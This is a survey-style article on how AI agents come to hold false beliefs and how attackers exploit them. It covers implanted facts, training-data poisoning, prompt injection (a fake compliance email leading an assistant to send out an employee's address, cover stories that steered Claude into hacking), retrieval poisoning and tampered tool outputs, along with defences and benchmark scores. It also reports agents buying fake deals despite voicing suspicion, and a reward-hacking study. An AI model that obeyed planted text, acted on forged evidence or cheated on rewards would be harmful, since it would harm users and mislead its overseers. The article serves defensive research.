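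Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, compared putting false facts in a model's prompt with training the model on them. For the prompt route, they gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, false facts and asked questions that depended on them. In one comparison, the model went along with the fact in 30% of its responses, but it did so without naming the prompt as its source in only 8% of all responses. They also used a tool called a Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that a model's intermediate activations point towards, and counted words such as "false" and "incorrect". These words came up far more often when the ordinary model had a false fact in its prompt than when it had none, and they rarely came up in models trained on the fact. The researchers took the ordinary model's readings while it processed answers written by another model, but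 they found a similar pattern when it only read the prompt.

Many of these facts contradicted what the model had learned. In one, New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. A forged certificate from an unfamiliar supplier contradicts nothing the model has learned, so there is less reason to expect an internal sign that it is false. The closest cases in the experiment are invented events dated after the model's training. Even models that Sutradhar and Roger had specially trained to absorb facts from the prompt tended to cite the prompt for these events.

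An agent can cite a source for a claim and still believe the claim. A buyer who writes "according to the certificate" may be fully convinced, and the citation helps the manager know what to check. Sutradhar and Roger count such citations as failures because they want a model that treats the supplied fact as its own knowledge, which would be useful in safety tests.

They largely got such a model by training it on documents about thousands of other false facts, with each document placed after a tag that stated its fact. On simple questions about new facts, the share of responses that followed the tag without citing it rose from 9% to 65% after training on 100 facts, and to 86% after 10,000. How far a model trusts its context therefore depends partly on its training. If a developer trained an agent to absorb the contents of a certain field in this way, an outsider who could write to that field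 would gain a great deal of influence over what the agent treats as true.

### How deep implanted facts go

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured how closely an implanted falsehood resembles real knowledge. Their main method was synthetic document finetuning, in which a language model writes articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the false fact as true, and the researchers train the target model on them. For each fact, they used 40,000 such documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compared the result with a model that had the fact only in a persuasive prompt. They also tried editing the weights directly, which performed poorly throughout.

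One of the 24 implanted facts was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the normal figure is 350°F. To see whether the model used this claim, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They tested whether it would stick to the claim by warning it that its training had included something false, and by having another model argue against the claim over four turns. They also applied a standard probe, which learns the difference between true and false statements from general knowledge, and an adversarial probe, which also learns from other implanted facts and so has a better chance of finding whatever sets implanted facts apart.

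| Test | Fact in the prompt | Fact trained in through documents |
|---|---|---|
| Use in related tasks | Mostly yes | Mostly yes |
| Resistance to challenge | Often gives way | Mostly holds |
| Standard probe | Mostly reads the fact as true | Mostly reads the fact as true |
| Adversarial probe | Detects the falsehood | Misses the most plausible falsehoods |

The results depended heavily on plausibility. The adversarial probe missed every trained-in falsehood about events after the model's original training, and three of the five about earlier events. Falsehoods that contradicted basic science held up much less well. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text. By the action criterion, the model believed the law when solving problems but not when criticising the text.

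The standard probe classified prompted facts as true, which seems to conflict with what Sutradhar and Roger found. The two teams used different models and instruments. Their prompts also differed: Slocum and colleagues chose the most effective of 20 prompts written to persuade, whereas Sutradhar and Roger stated the fact in a tag. A well-argued forgery may therefore affect a model differently from a bare assertion, but neither experiment settles this.

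A belief can also pass the behavioural tests without changing what the model learns later. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score during training. Models that learn to do this can start to misbehave in other ways, apparently because they associate cheating with bad conduct in general. They trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But when they taught it to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

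In a control experiment, documents linked reward hacking to a particular style of ethical reasoning, and that link carried over into later training as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association more easily than override an old one. They tested one model in one training environment, and an attitude to cheating is not quite a factual belief. Still, their result is a reason not to treat good scores on belief tests as proof that the old belief is gone.

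### Poisoned training data

An adversary could use the same mechanism by publishing false documents where developers collect training text, which is called poisoning the training data. A manufacturer that wants to hide a chair recall, for example, could post reviews, trade articles and safety summaries written as if no recall had happened. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier findings that when claims in the training data conflict, models favour those that appear more often or come from sources that look trustworthy. They also found that variety among the documents matters a great deal, more than rewording the same text. The manufacturer would therefore want many different documents that appear to come from reliable sources.

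The experiments show that such a belief can form, but not how easily an outsider could cause it. Slocum and colleagues controlled the whole training mix, and half of it concerned the false fact. An outsider's pages would be a tiny part of the hundreds of billions or trillions of words and word fragments in a large model's original training, and developers filter what they collect. An obscure claim with little evidence against it is the most likely to succeed, so a false claim about a recall that few people wrote about would be more likely to work than one about the capital of Canada.

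Poisoning is harder to trace than a forged certificate because the log of the agent's searches and emails contains no false page. The agent cannot say where it learned the claim, and it may invent support for it. Sutradhar and Roger's specially trained models made up authorities for a false fact and dismissed the true account as outdated, much as models trained on the fact itself do.

### Suspicion without caution

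An agent may also voice a doubt and then act as if it had none. Slobodan Manic of the website No Hacks reports seeing this in Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, his account of having nine models shop for Christmas presents on 14 and 15 November 2026. Each model could search ten listings, ask the shopper a question, and buy. In some trials, one listing was an implausible bargain, with a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews and priced at a fifth to a quarter of the others. For example, one scented candle cost $6 while the others cost $24 to $40. The models made 6,156 simulated purchases and chose the bargain in 1,202 of the 3,240 trials that contained it.

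| Model | Developer and tier | Bought the fake |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | Anthropic, top | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google, top | 16% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI, top | 22% |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI, fast | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Google, fast | 42% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | OpenAI, middle | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google, middle | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet | Anthropic, middle | 57% |
| Claude Haiku | Anthropic, fast | 60% |

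Each developer's top model did best, but at Google and OpenAI the fast, cheap model did better than the middle one. Manic does not know why Claude Opus never bought the fake, and guesses that Anthropic trained it to look for such offers. One listing on every shelf had a hidden instruction for AIs to choose it, which worked only 14 times in 6,156 trips, each time on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Resisting hidden instructions was evidently a separate skill from spotting the fake, since Claude Haiku never obeyed them but bought the fake more often than any other model.

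The models bought the fake in 19% of trials when the shopper stated no preference, but in 40% when the shopper asked for the very best product and 53% when the shopper asked for the best value. They also bought it more often when it was listed first (65%) than when it was not (34%). A request for value may reasonably change how much risk an agent takes. But the position of a listing, which Manic varied between trips, is not evidence of whether the offer is genuine, so evidence alone cannot explain these choices.

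In 315 trials a model wrote that the offer looked suspicious, but it still bought the fake in 137 of them (43%). That is no lower than the overall rate of 37%, although the comparison is rough because some models do not show their reasoning. Claude Sonnet noted that one price was low enough to be a trap, found nothing else in the data to confirm it, and bought the product. Search Engine Journal also mentions a Stanford test on same-day news, in which the older Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged a planted false detail 78% of the time but answered correctly only 46% of the time.

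Manic invented all the shops and products, and the agents had no outside source to consult, so the 37% is not an estimate of how often real shopping agents fall for fraud. According to a Russian press report, *ИИ-агенты покупают поддельные скидки в 37% случаев*, he reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many developers' models, rather than through the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude apps, which may add their own checks.

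Whether the suspicious agents held a false belief depends on how sure they were. Suppose a candle is worth $30 to the shopper, and a genuine one costs $28, a gain of $2. If the $6 offer is genuine with probability *p*, its expected gain is 30*p* − 6 dollars, which exceeds $2 once *p* is above about 0.27. An agent could think the offer was probably fake and still expect a larger gain from buying it. Such an agent would be gambling with the shopper's money without being deceived. Manic did not ask the models for probabilities, so his data cannot distinguish agents that gambled from agents that had reasoned away their doubts.

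The calculation leaves out the possibility of stolen card details or a present missing on Christmas morning. It also leaves out the option of asking the shopper, which would have taken the agent almost no effort. In the 315 trials where a model voiced suspicion, it asked the shopper a question 10 times, and all 10 questions were about the size of the slippers.

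## False beliefs about who is speaking and what the situation is

The purchasing agent should pay an invoice once the finance department approves it. If a supplier writes a paragraph into its quote that the agent mistakes for this approval, the agent pays as it would for any approved invoice. This kind of prompt injection plants a false belief about authority. The agent can be right about the chairs, the price and the certificate, and still send the money because it believes the supplier's paragraph came from the finance department.

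Under Ward and colleagues' behavioural test, the agent acted on a false belief about the author if it would have ignored the paragraph had it seen that the supplier wrote it. An agent that would have obeyed the paragraph whoever wrote it did not act on such a belief. Early models often obeyed text regardless of its author. OpenAI recalls that an attacker could edit a Wikipedia article to add direct instructions to visiting agents, and that models with no training against such text would often follow them. As models became less susceptible to bare commands, attackers began to supply reasons to obey.

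### From commands to office email

In 2025, outside security researchers reported to OpenAI an email that attacked ChatGPT in this newer way. It reads like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring. Some of the tasks it lists, such as finishing job descriptions, are ordinary office work. The harmful task is to find an employee's name and address in the mailbox and submit them to an outside destination that the email presents as a compliance system. The email also says that the recipient's AI assistant is fully authorised to do this.

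According to OpenAI, the email worked 50% of the time in testing when the user asked for research into the day's emails about a new employee process. The figure covers one email, one request and the version of ChatGPT in use at the time, so it doesn't indicate how often such attacks succeed in general. It does show how well the email suited the task. The agent had to read the email to do what the user wanted, and following its instructions looked like progress on the same job.

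An agent could know that a third party sent an email and still be deceived about what the user has permitted. Fraud against employees often works this way. An accountant who pays a fake invoice usually knows that it came by email, but believes that the chief executive approved it. Labelling the message "outside email" would correct a mistake about who wrote it, but wouldn't show whether the user had really given the permission it mentions.

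OpenAI compares the agent to a customer support worker who can issue refunds and hears all day from people who may be lying to get one. An employer expects the worker to be fooled occasionally, so it builds a cap on refunds into the system that applies whatever the worker believes.

### Cover stories

An attacker who is the agent's user can lie to it about the situation without impersonating anyone. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group of hackers had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. The hackers told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was carrying out defensive tests. They also split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless.

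Claude was right about who was giving the instructions, but wrong about the situation. A hired security tester and an intruder do much the same things to a network, but the tester has the owner's consent. The model usually can't check for that consent because it lies outside the conversation. If the model believes a false claim of consent, it has little reason to object.

Refusing all such requests would be a poor solution, because it would also turn away people who are trying to secure their own systems. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the user is the attacker, the model only needs to refuse, whereas an agent that meets planted text has to ignore it and still finish the user's task. Refusing a user is easy when the request is plainly harmful, but harder when a good cover story makes it look like a request from a real tester.

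Attackers can also plant cover stories in text from outside sources. Suppose a supplier's attachment includes a note that the company's payment system is in test mode this week and moves no real money. The purchasing agent might then make a €45,000 payment, believing it to be a test, without the approval it would normally seek. The attachment contains no commands, so a filter that looks for them would not catch it.

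An attacker in conversation with a model can build up a false story gradually. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes tests on 15 models from five developers, using 30,090 single messages and 1,456 longer conversations. The attacks appear to have come directly from the person talking to the model, not from planted text. Against GPT-5.4, single messages succeeded 2.7% of the time and longer conversations 24.7%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 3.6% and 16.2%. Cisco's explanation is that real attackers rephrase refused requests, split up tasks, adopt personas and escalate slowly. Single messages succeeded more often than longer conversations against three small Amazon models, and the ranking of models differed between the two tests. Many of the tested models have since been replaced by newer ones.

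### False beliefs about the other party

An agent may also treat people differently depending on what it believes they are. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a classic task from social psychology. They divided 64 simulated agents into two arbitrary groups and asked each agent to split points between two recipients by choosing one of 13 columns in a payoff table. Column 7 is the midpoint, and lower columns give more to the first recipient and less to the second. When the first recipient belonged to the agent's own group and the second to the other group, a choice below 7 favoured the agent's own group.

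Three versions of the table varied how much the other side lost for each point the agent's side gained: double the gain, the same amount, or half. Wang and colleagues compared an other group made up of agents with one they described as entirely human. They then tried to make the agents doubt that the humans were human, in two ways:

- False profile: they wrote into the agent's standing description of itself that its counterparts were not human.
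- False memories: after each round the agent wrote a note to itself, and the attack added a sentence to the note before it went into memory.

To find effective sentences for the second method, they tested a small collection in short runs. After each run, they asked the agent how strongly it believed that it was dealing with a live human, as a number *b* between 0 and 1. Each sentence earned a reward of −*b*, so the sentences that most weakened this belief came up more often in later runs. The agent itself rewrote the least effective ones.

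| Average column chosen | Double loss | Equal loss | Half loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other group are agents | 4.67 | 4.17 | 2.84 |
| Other group are humans | 6.73 | 6.72 | 6.95 |
| Humans, with false profile | 6.53 | 6.38 | 6.16 |
| Humans, with false memories | 6.34 | 3.05 | 2.82 |
| Humans, with both | 6.02 | 2.88 | 2.22 |
| Humans, with both and a defence | 6.89 | 6.96 | 6.70 |

When both recipients belonged to the same group, the averages stayed between about 6.5 and 7.4. The agents therefore favoured their own side against other agents but not against humans, and the false beliefs brought the favouritism back. The false profile had a small effect that faded over the rounds. The false memories had a large, lasting effect in two of the three tables. Wang and colleagues infer that models have learned a norm of fairness towards humans that applies only while they believe a human is present.

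The experiment involved no real people or stakes, so it is hard to say how a purchasing agent would treat a supplier's sales clerk it mistook for a bot. The attacker also had unusual access, and could edit an agent's profile or add a sentence to each of its notes. The experiment doesn't show that someone who can only send emails could have the same effect.

The defence in the last row keeps facts about the other party's identity in protected fields that ordinary text can't overwrite, and checks notes for unverified claims about identity before saving them. With the defence in place, the difference between groups was no longer statistically significant. Wang and colleagues call the defence a minimal prototype and tested it against the same attack as before, not one revised to get past it.

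### Ranking and marking the sources

Developers train an agent to rank the sources of its instructions so that it does not obey strangers. They create situations in which two sources conflict and reward the agent for following the higher-ranked one. For example, a company rule may forbid advance payments while a user demands one. Text from tools and web pages has no authority in this ranking.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override system or developer instructions. In separate tests, it resisted 99.79% of attacks that placed instructions in third-party content, up from 96.23%. The failure rate for these attacks therefore fell about eighteenfold, but it was still about twenty times the rate for users' attempts. GPT-5.6 showed a similar gap, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains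 and Agent Risks* (2026).

OpenAI also put its models in a simulated environment where, while browsing, they came across a message board with posts urging them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 52% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, although it interacted with the board in 27% of runs. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% does not estimate how often the model would follow such instructions in ordinary use.

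A ranking of sources only helps if the model can tell which one a passage came from, and Ye and colleagues' results suggest that a passage's style can outweigh its label. Developers can make the label harder to miss by marking outside text throughout, not just at the beginning and end. For example, the harness can put an unusual symbol between all the words of a web page. Marks can also help protect what an agent stores in memory.

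Ranking and marking do little against a cover story from the user, because the user really does rank high. The restructuring email can also get past them, because an agent that treats the email purely as information may still believe its claim that the agent has authorisation. To resist, the agent would need a further rule that only a principal can grant permission and that a third party's report of a permission doesn't count.

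### Input classifiers

Some companies use a classifier, a separate program that is often a small language model, to screen incoming text for injections before it reaches the agent. OpenAI finds that such filters usually miss fully developed social engineering, partly because they lack the necessary context. A classifier that receives only the restructuring email can't determine whether last week's meeting took place or what the user agreed to there. Access to the calendar and the user's request might help, but a confident false claim about a private conversation would still be hard to refute.

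Classifiers also cause problems when they correctly detect an attack. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* explains that PromptGuard, one such tool, throws out the whole email or document when it flags something. In one test on a small open model, an agent protected by PromptGuard resisted slightly more attacks than an agent that He and colleagues had trained to resist them, but it finished only 16.19% of users' tasks, while the trained agent finished 58.10%. If a supplier's quote contains both a fair price and an injected command, the purchasing agent needs a way to ignore the command and keep the price.

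### Adversarial training and the variety of attacks

In adversarial training, a developer attacks its own model, collects the attacks that work, and trains the model to carry on with the user's task despite them. The developer usually collects these attacks with an automated attacker, a language model that writes injections and is rewarded whenever one succeeds. OpenAI uses GPT-Red for this.

A better attacker may not produce a safer model, according to He and colleagues. They tested two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B, across 560 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. PISmith also yielded more working attacks, 7,132 compared with 4,282.

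The researchers then trained each model on each collection in two ways. In imitation training, the model learned to copy the steps it would have taken without the injection. In reinforcement learning, it tried the tasks itself and scored 1 if it finished the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise. They tested the trained models on 40 new pairs against three attacks that the training hadn't included. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack did best.

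| Model and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings. There were only 40 test pairs, however, and although the first row differs by eight hijacked tasks (19 against 11), the others differ by only one or two. On Llama-8B the two collections were also nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks), so those rows are a poor test of whether quantity matters. The experiment is good evidence that more attacks don't guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence that they often make it worse.

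He and colleagues suspect that both attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, had stopped finding new tricks. Once an attacker learns that it can succeed by telling the agent its task is already finished, it can keep earning the reward by rewording that claim. Both attackers were also rewarded for variety, but this was measured by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it met its variety target by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

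To test the suspicion, He and colleagues measured how much the attacks varied in technique. A language model described how each successful injection redirected the agent, leaving out names and account numbers. A mathematical method then reduced the thousands of descriptions to a small set of recurring techniques that can be combined to reconstruct the rest. Another model scored how well this set explained an unseen attack, with *E* running from 0 (a new technique) to 1 (fully familiar). As RL-Hammer kept collecting attacks against Qwen3-4B, its set stopped improving at an *E* of about 0.20 on one family of unseen attacks. PISmith's set stagnated or got worse.

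The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, pays its attacker an extra reward for novelty:

*r* = *s* × (1 − *E*)

Here *s* is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't. Reworded old tricks and strange texts that fail to fool the agent both get almost no reward. With this reward, the attacker's set of techniques scored about 0.60 on the same unseen attacks. He and colleagues have not checked the model that grades *E* against human judgement, as Help Net Security notes, so the scores are more useful for comparing the attackers than for measuring coverage exactly.

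Adversarial training can also make an agent less useful. An agent that stops work whenever it sees something suspicious avoids the attack but doesn't complete the user's task. Imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama-8B completed from 40.21% to 15.46%. Reinforcement learning did less damage, but its single score doesn't distinguish failures caused by obeying the attacker from those caused by giving up. PIPETTE gives feedback on individual words and trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. Help Net Security reports that Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks after this training, slightly more than the 61.86% it completed before any training.

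### How the newest models score

The most widely reported figures come from Gray Swan, a security company that collects injections from public competitions. It mainly measures the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds in a given scenario. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, scored 2.0% on this measure. Anthropic had recently announced Mythos 5 as the best performer so far.

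In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that two versions of Gemini 4 came first on prompt injection, with Anthropic's models close behind. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

| Model | Developer | Attack success within 15 attempts | Where the figure appeared |
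|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% | Developer's report |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 2.3% | Gray Swan's tracker |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.5% | Gray Swan's tracker |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% | Developer's report |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2.8% | Developer's report |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% | Developer's report |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 8.5% | Developer's report |
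| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0% | Developer's report |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64.7% | Gray Swan's tracker |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | 94.3% | Gray Swan's tracker |

The figures come from different runs, and perhaps from different selections of attacks and safeguards, so a gap of a point or less means little, but the gap between the top and the bottom is real. A company that uses an open model such as Nemotron for its purchasing agent without further protection should expect a determined supplier's attack to succeed.

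Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios where the agent used a web browser. According to The Decoder, this holds only with Auto Mode, which scans incoming text for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. Without it, the attack success rate was 3.7% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for the smaller Sonnet 5. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of all possible attacks, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% would be compatible with seeing none succeed, and real attackers don't choose at random.

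### Attempts, settings and adaptive attackers

A low success rate for one attempt can hide a high rate for many. If an attack on scenario *i* works with probability *p*ᵢ each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ

and the published figure is the average over all scenarios. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported a success rate of 4.7% for one strong attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the formula would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The real figures grew more slowly, which suggests that some scenarios were very hard to break and others quite easy. An attacker who can choose the scenario will look for the easy ones.

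The setting matters at least as much. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, withstood all 200 attacks in a restricted programming environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards reduced the 200-attack figure to 57.1%. A company that lets its purchasing agent click through suppliers' websites therefore can't judge the risk from a score on programming tasks.

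Most published scores also come from fixed sets of attacks. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 1,810 injections that Gray Swan had selected from its competitions in the first months of 2026. The people who wrote them couldn't tailor them to the model's weaknesses because it hadn't come out yet. Fifteen attempts from a fixed set are a weaker test than 15 attempts by someone who reads each reply and revises the next message. OpenAI's internal figure of 99.79% may also partly reflect practice against GPT-Red, which contributed to both the training and the test.

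Fixed test sets also go out of date. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models pass them almost perfectly. Attackers also change their methods. At the launch of the tracker, Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, warned that attackers now use long passages resembling computer code, which models mistake for genuine instructions. A model with no practice on such passages can still score well on a test that uses last spring's office emails.

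*The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper from October 2025, tested 12 published defences with attacks revised to beat each one. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

PIPETTE held up better, though in a smaller test. Ready-made attacks worked less than 0.5% of the time, on average, on the two small models. He and colleagues also used two adaptive attackers, in which one language model keeps rewriting an injection while another judges how close it came to success. With around 250 attempts per task, these succeeded on 0 to 10% of the 40 test tasks, depending on the model. The researchers made the test harder by choosing tasks on which simple attacks already worked against the untrained Qwen3-4B. But the attacking model had only 4 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that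 an attacker with more resources might succeed more often.

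## False evidence in search results, documents and tools

An agent that ignores every planted command can still act on false evidence. For example, a supplier whose chairs failed a fire test could publish a fake trade magazine test report that lists them as passing, and an AI purchasing agent might order the chairs as a result.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) gives this kind of attack an exact form. For a question *q*, the adversary chooses a false conclusion and writes a set of passages *M* that support it. Each passage is relevant to the question, looks credible and is misleading. If *E* is the evidence the agent would otherwise have found, it now works from

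*E* ∪ *M*

The model, its instructions and its tools stay the same. The passages contain no instructions, so a filter that detects commands won't flag them. Ranking the sources of instructions doesn't help either, because the agent can believe a test result on a web page without giving the page any authority over what it does.

### How a planted passage reaches the agent

Researchers first studied this attack on document stores. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) gives two conditions that a planted passage must meet. The search method must select the passage for the target question, and the passage, once in the context, must lead the model to the attacker's answer. These conditions can conflict, since a passage that merely repeats the question is easy to find but doesn't mislead the model.

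An attacker can make the planted text by joining two pieces. One is a false account of about 30 words, which a language model writes and then tests to make sure it produces the wanted answer on its own. The other is the question itself, included so that a search for that question is likely to find the text. The attacker doesn't need access to the document store's contents, the search method or the model that answers, but has to guess what people will ask.

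Zou and colleagues planted five such passages for each of 100 questions in a collection of 2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia. Google's PaLM 2, their main test model, gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. When the passages contained only the repeated question, the attack worked 3% of the time. When they contained only the false account, it worked 69% of the time, because the search found about half of them. Passages that openly instructed the model to give the false answer worked 62% of the time.

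The 97% was measured when the model usually saw little except the attacker's version, because the system retrieved five passages per question and about 96% of the retrieved passages were planted. The experiment shows how easily a few passages can crowd out millions of others, but it is much weaker evidence about what a model does when true and false passages disagree. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) comes closer to that situation by allowing the attacker only one planted text per question, and reports that this still outperformed earlier attacks.

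### One false document among true ones

Newer models also tend to accept false evidence even when they have the correct information. *DRNOISE* (2026) describes a test in which agents answered questions from original records, with and without one extra document that gave a conflicting false answer. The extra document cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.7% to 15.7%. Accuracy fell to 26.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and to 1.0% for both DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiMo v2.5.

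Most of these errors repeated the planted answer. Gemini switched to it on 72.6% of the questions it had got right without the document, GPT-5.4 on 80.4% and MiMo on 96.3%. GPT-5.4 and MiMo had been almost equally accurate on clean records, so a buyer could not have told from an ordinary test which of them would resist better.

*The Synthetic Web* (2026) tested six leading models on an artificial internet with one plausible false article at the top of the search results. The models lost most of their accuracy. They hardly searched more than usual, although they had unlimited access to true articles, and their stated confidence poorly matched how often they were right.

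False text lowers an agent's accuracy mainly when it is relevant to the question. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a relevant false passage lowered the accuracy of single agents by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and the task. Filler, irrelevant truths and irrelevant falsehoods changed accuracy by at most 6 points, with one exception, so the drop comes from what the relevant passage claims and not just from the extra text.

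In most of these experiments, the researchers put the false document where the agent was sure to see it, so they measured how often an agent believes a falsehood it has found. That rate is higher than the chance that a given false page fools an agent on the open web, where the supplier must also get the page into the search results.

### When the tools return falsehoods

The most detailed study of this problem is *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, by Zhan, Zhou and colleagues at Imperial College London (2026). They imagine an adversary who sits between an agent and its tools and can change what the tools return, but cannot touch the model's weights, instructions or internal state. They call this a man in the tool, after the man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone intercepts messages between two computers.

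Few attackers control a search engine in this way, but many can influence its results. Zhan and colleagues consider the attack most feasible where agents choose outside tools by their descriptions, or where users can add to a document store. It is harder on the open web, where the attacker has to manipulate search rankings, and harder still where an agent can use only a fixed set of closed services.

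Researchers built a program called Potemkin that intercepts an agent's tool calls and swaps in false results. In the main test, agents had to decide whether each of 150 real-world claims was true. Fact-checkers had already judged these claims. Every search returned ten passages, of which one, three or five were false. Google's Gemini 2.5 models wrote the false text, so that no model under test would read its own writing.

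The main measure is the drift rate, the share of answered questions that the agent gets wrong:

DR = Pr(*r* ≠ *y* | *r* ≠ ⊥)

Here *r* is the agent's verdict, *y* is the correct one, and ⊥ means the agent abstained. Suppose an agent faces 100 questions, abstains on 20 and gets 34 wrong. It answers 80, so its drift rate is 34/80, or 42.5%, while its error rate over all questions is 34%. A more cautious agent might abstain on 60 and get 17 wrong. Its drift rate would also be 42.5% (17/40), but it would give its user half as many wrong answers. A company choosing an agent needs both rates, and should also check how many questions the agent leaves unanswered.

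With half the passages false, five models from late 2025 and early 2026 had a mean drift rate of 42.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 26.3%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 39.1%. Three Chinese models, Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were between 46.5% and 52.4%. Each figure comes from fewer than 100 runs, so the margin of error is about nine points or more either way, too wide to rank the last three reliably. Developers have released stronger models since.

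An older group of models, which Zhan and colleagues tested in more depth, had a mean drift rate of 58.4% under the same conditions.

| Older model | No false passages | 1 in 10 false | 3 in 10 false | 5 in 10 false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.0% | 29.3% | 43.3% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.4% | 33.3% | 58.7% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 37.3% | 54.7% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.7% | 34.7% | 50.7% | 66.2% |
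| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.8% | 71.1% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| All runs | 7.9% | 40.2% | 55.8% | 57.9% |

The drift rate counts every wrong answer, including those an agent would have given anyway. The first column shows that the older models were wrong 7.9% of the time without false passages, so the attack accounts for about 50 of the 57.9 points in the last column. The researchers give no baseline for the newer models, so it is impossible to say exactly how much of their 42.5% the false passages caused.

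A single false passage among ten caused most of the damage. Going from three false passages to five increased the damage by only about two points on average, although DeepSeek-V3 kept getting worse. An attacker therefore doesn't need to fill most of the search results, which is consistent with the finding in *DRNOISE* that a single document can be enough.

### Style and hedging

Zhan and colleagues tested the same false content in three styles and found that the neutral version, written like a news agency report, misled agents most. Its drift rate was 54.8%, against 42.4% for a formal version with citations and statistics and 36.9% for an informal, vague version written like a rumour. The researchers had expected academic prose to mislead agents most, but the neutral version had the highest rate in all five of the older models. In one case, two dry sentences about what a New Zealand law permits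 led GPT-4o to call a false claim true with high confidence, giving a reason that closely followed the planted text.

Their explanation is that training has taught models to distrust persuasive text but not plain statements of fact. The experiment doesn't test this directly, and *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* suggests otherwise. It compared eight kinds of passage on three models and found that style made little difference. Relative to a plain false statement, each style multiplied the odds of an error (errors divided by correct answers) by between 0.67 and 1.28. The equivalent figures in the Imperial College experiment, relative to neutral prose, were about 0.6 for the formal style and about 0.5 for the rumour style, though even the rumours produced a drift rate more than four times the older models' baseline. The two studies used different models and tasks, but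 both suggest that a supplier would lose nothing by writing its fake test report plainly.

Another experiment used pairs of claims that differed only in whether the wording was cautious ("results suggest") or certain ("results prove"). The older models wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims when the wording was cautious and 6.8% when it was certain. Their error rates on false claims were nearly the same, at 43.1% for cautious wording and 45.7% for certain wording.

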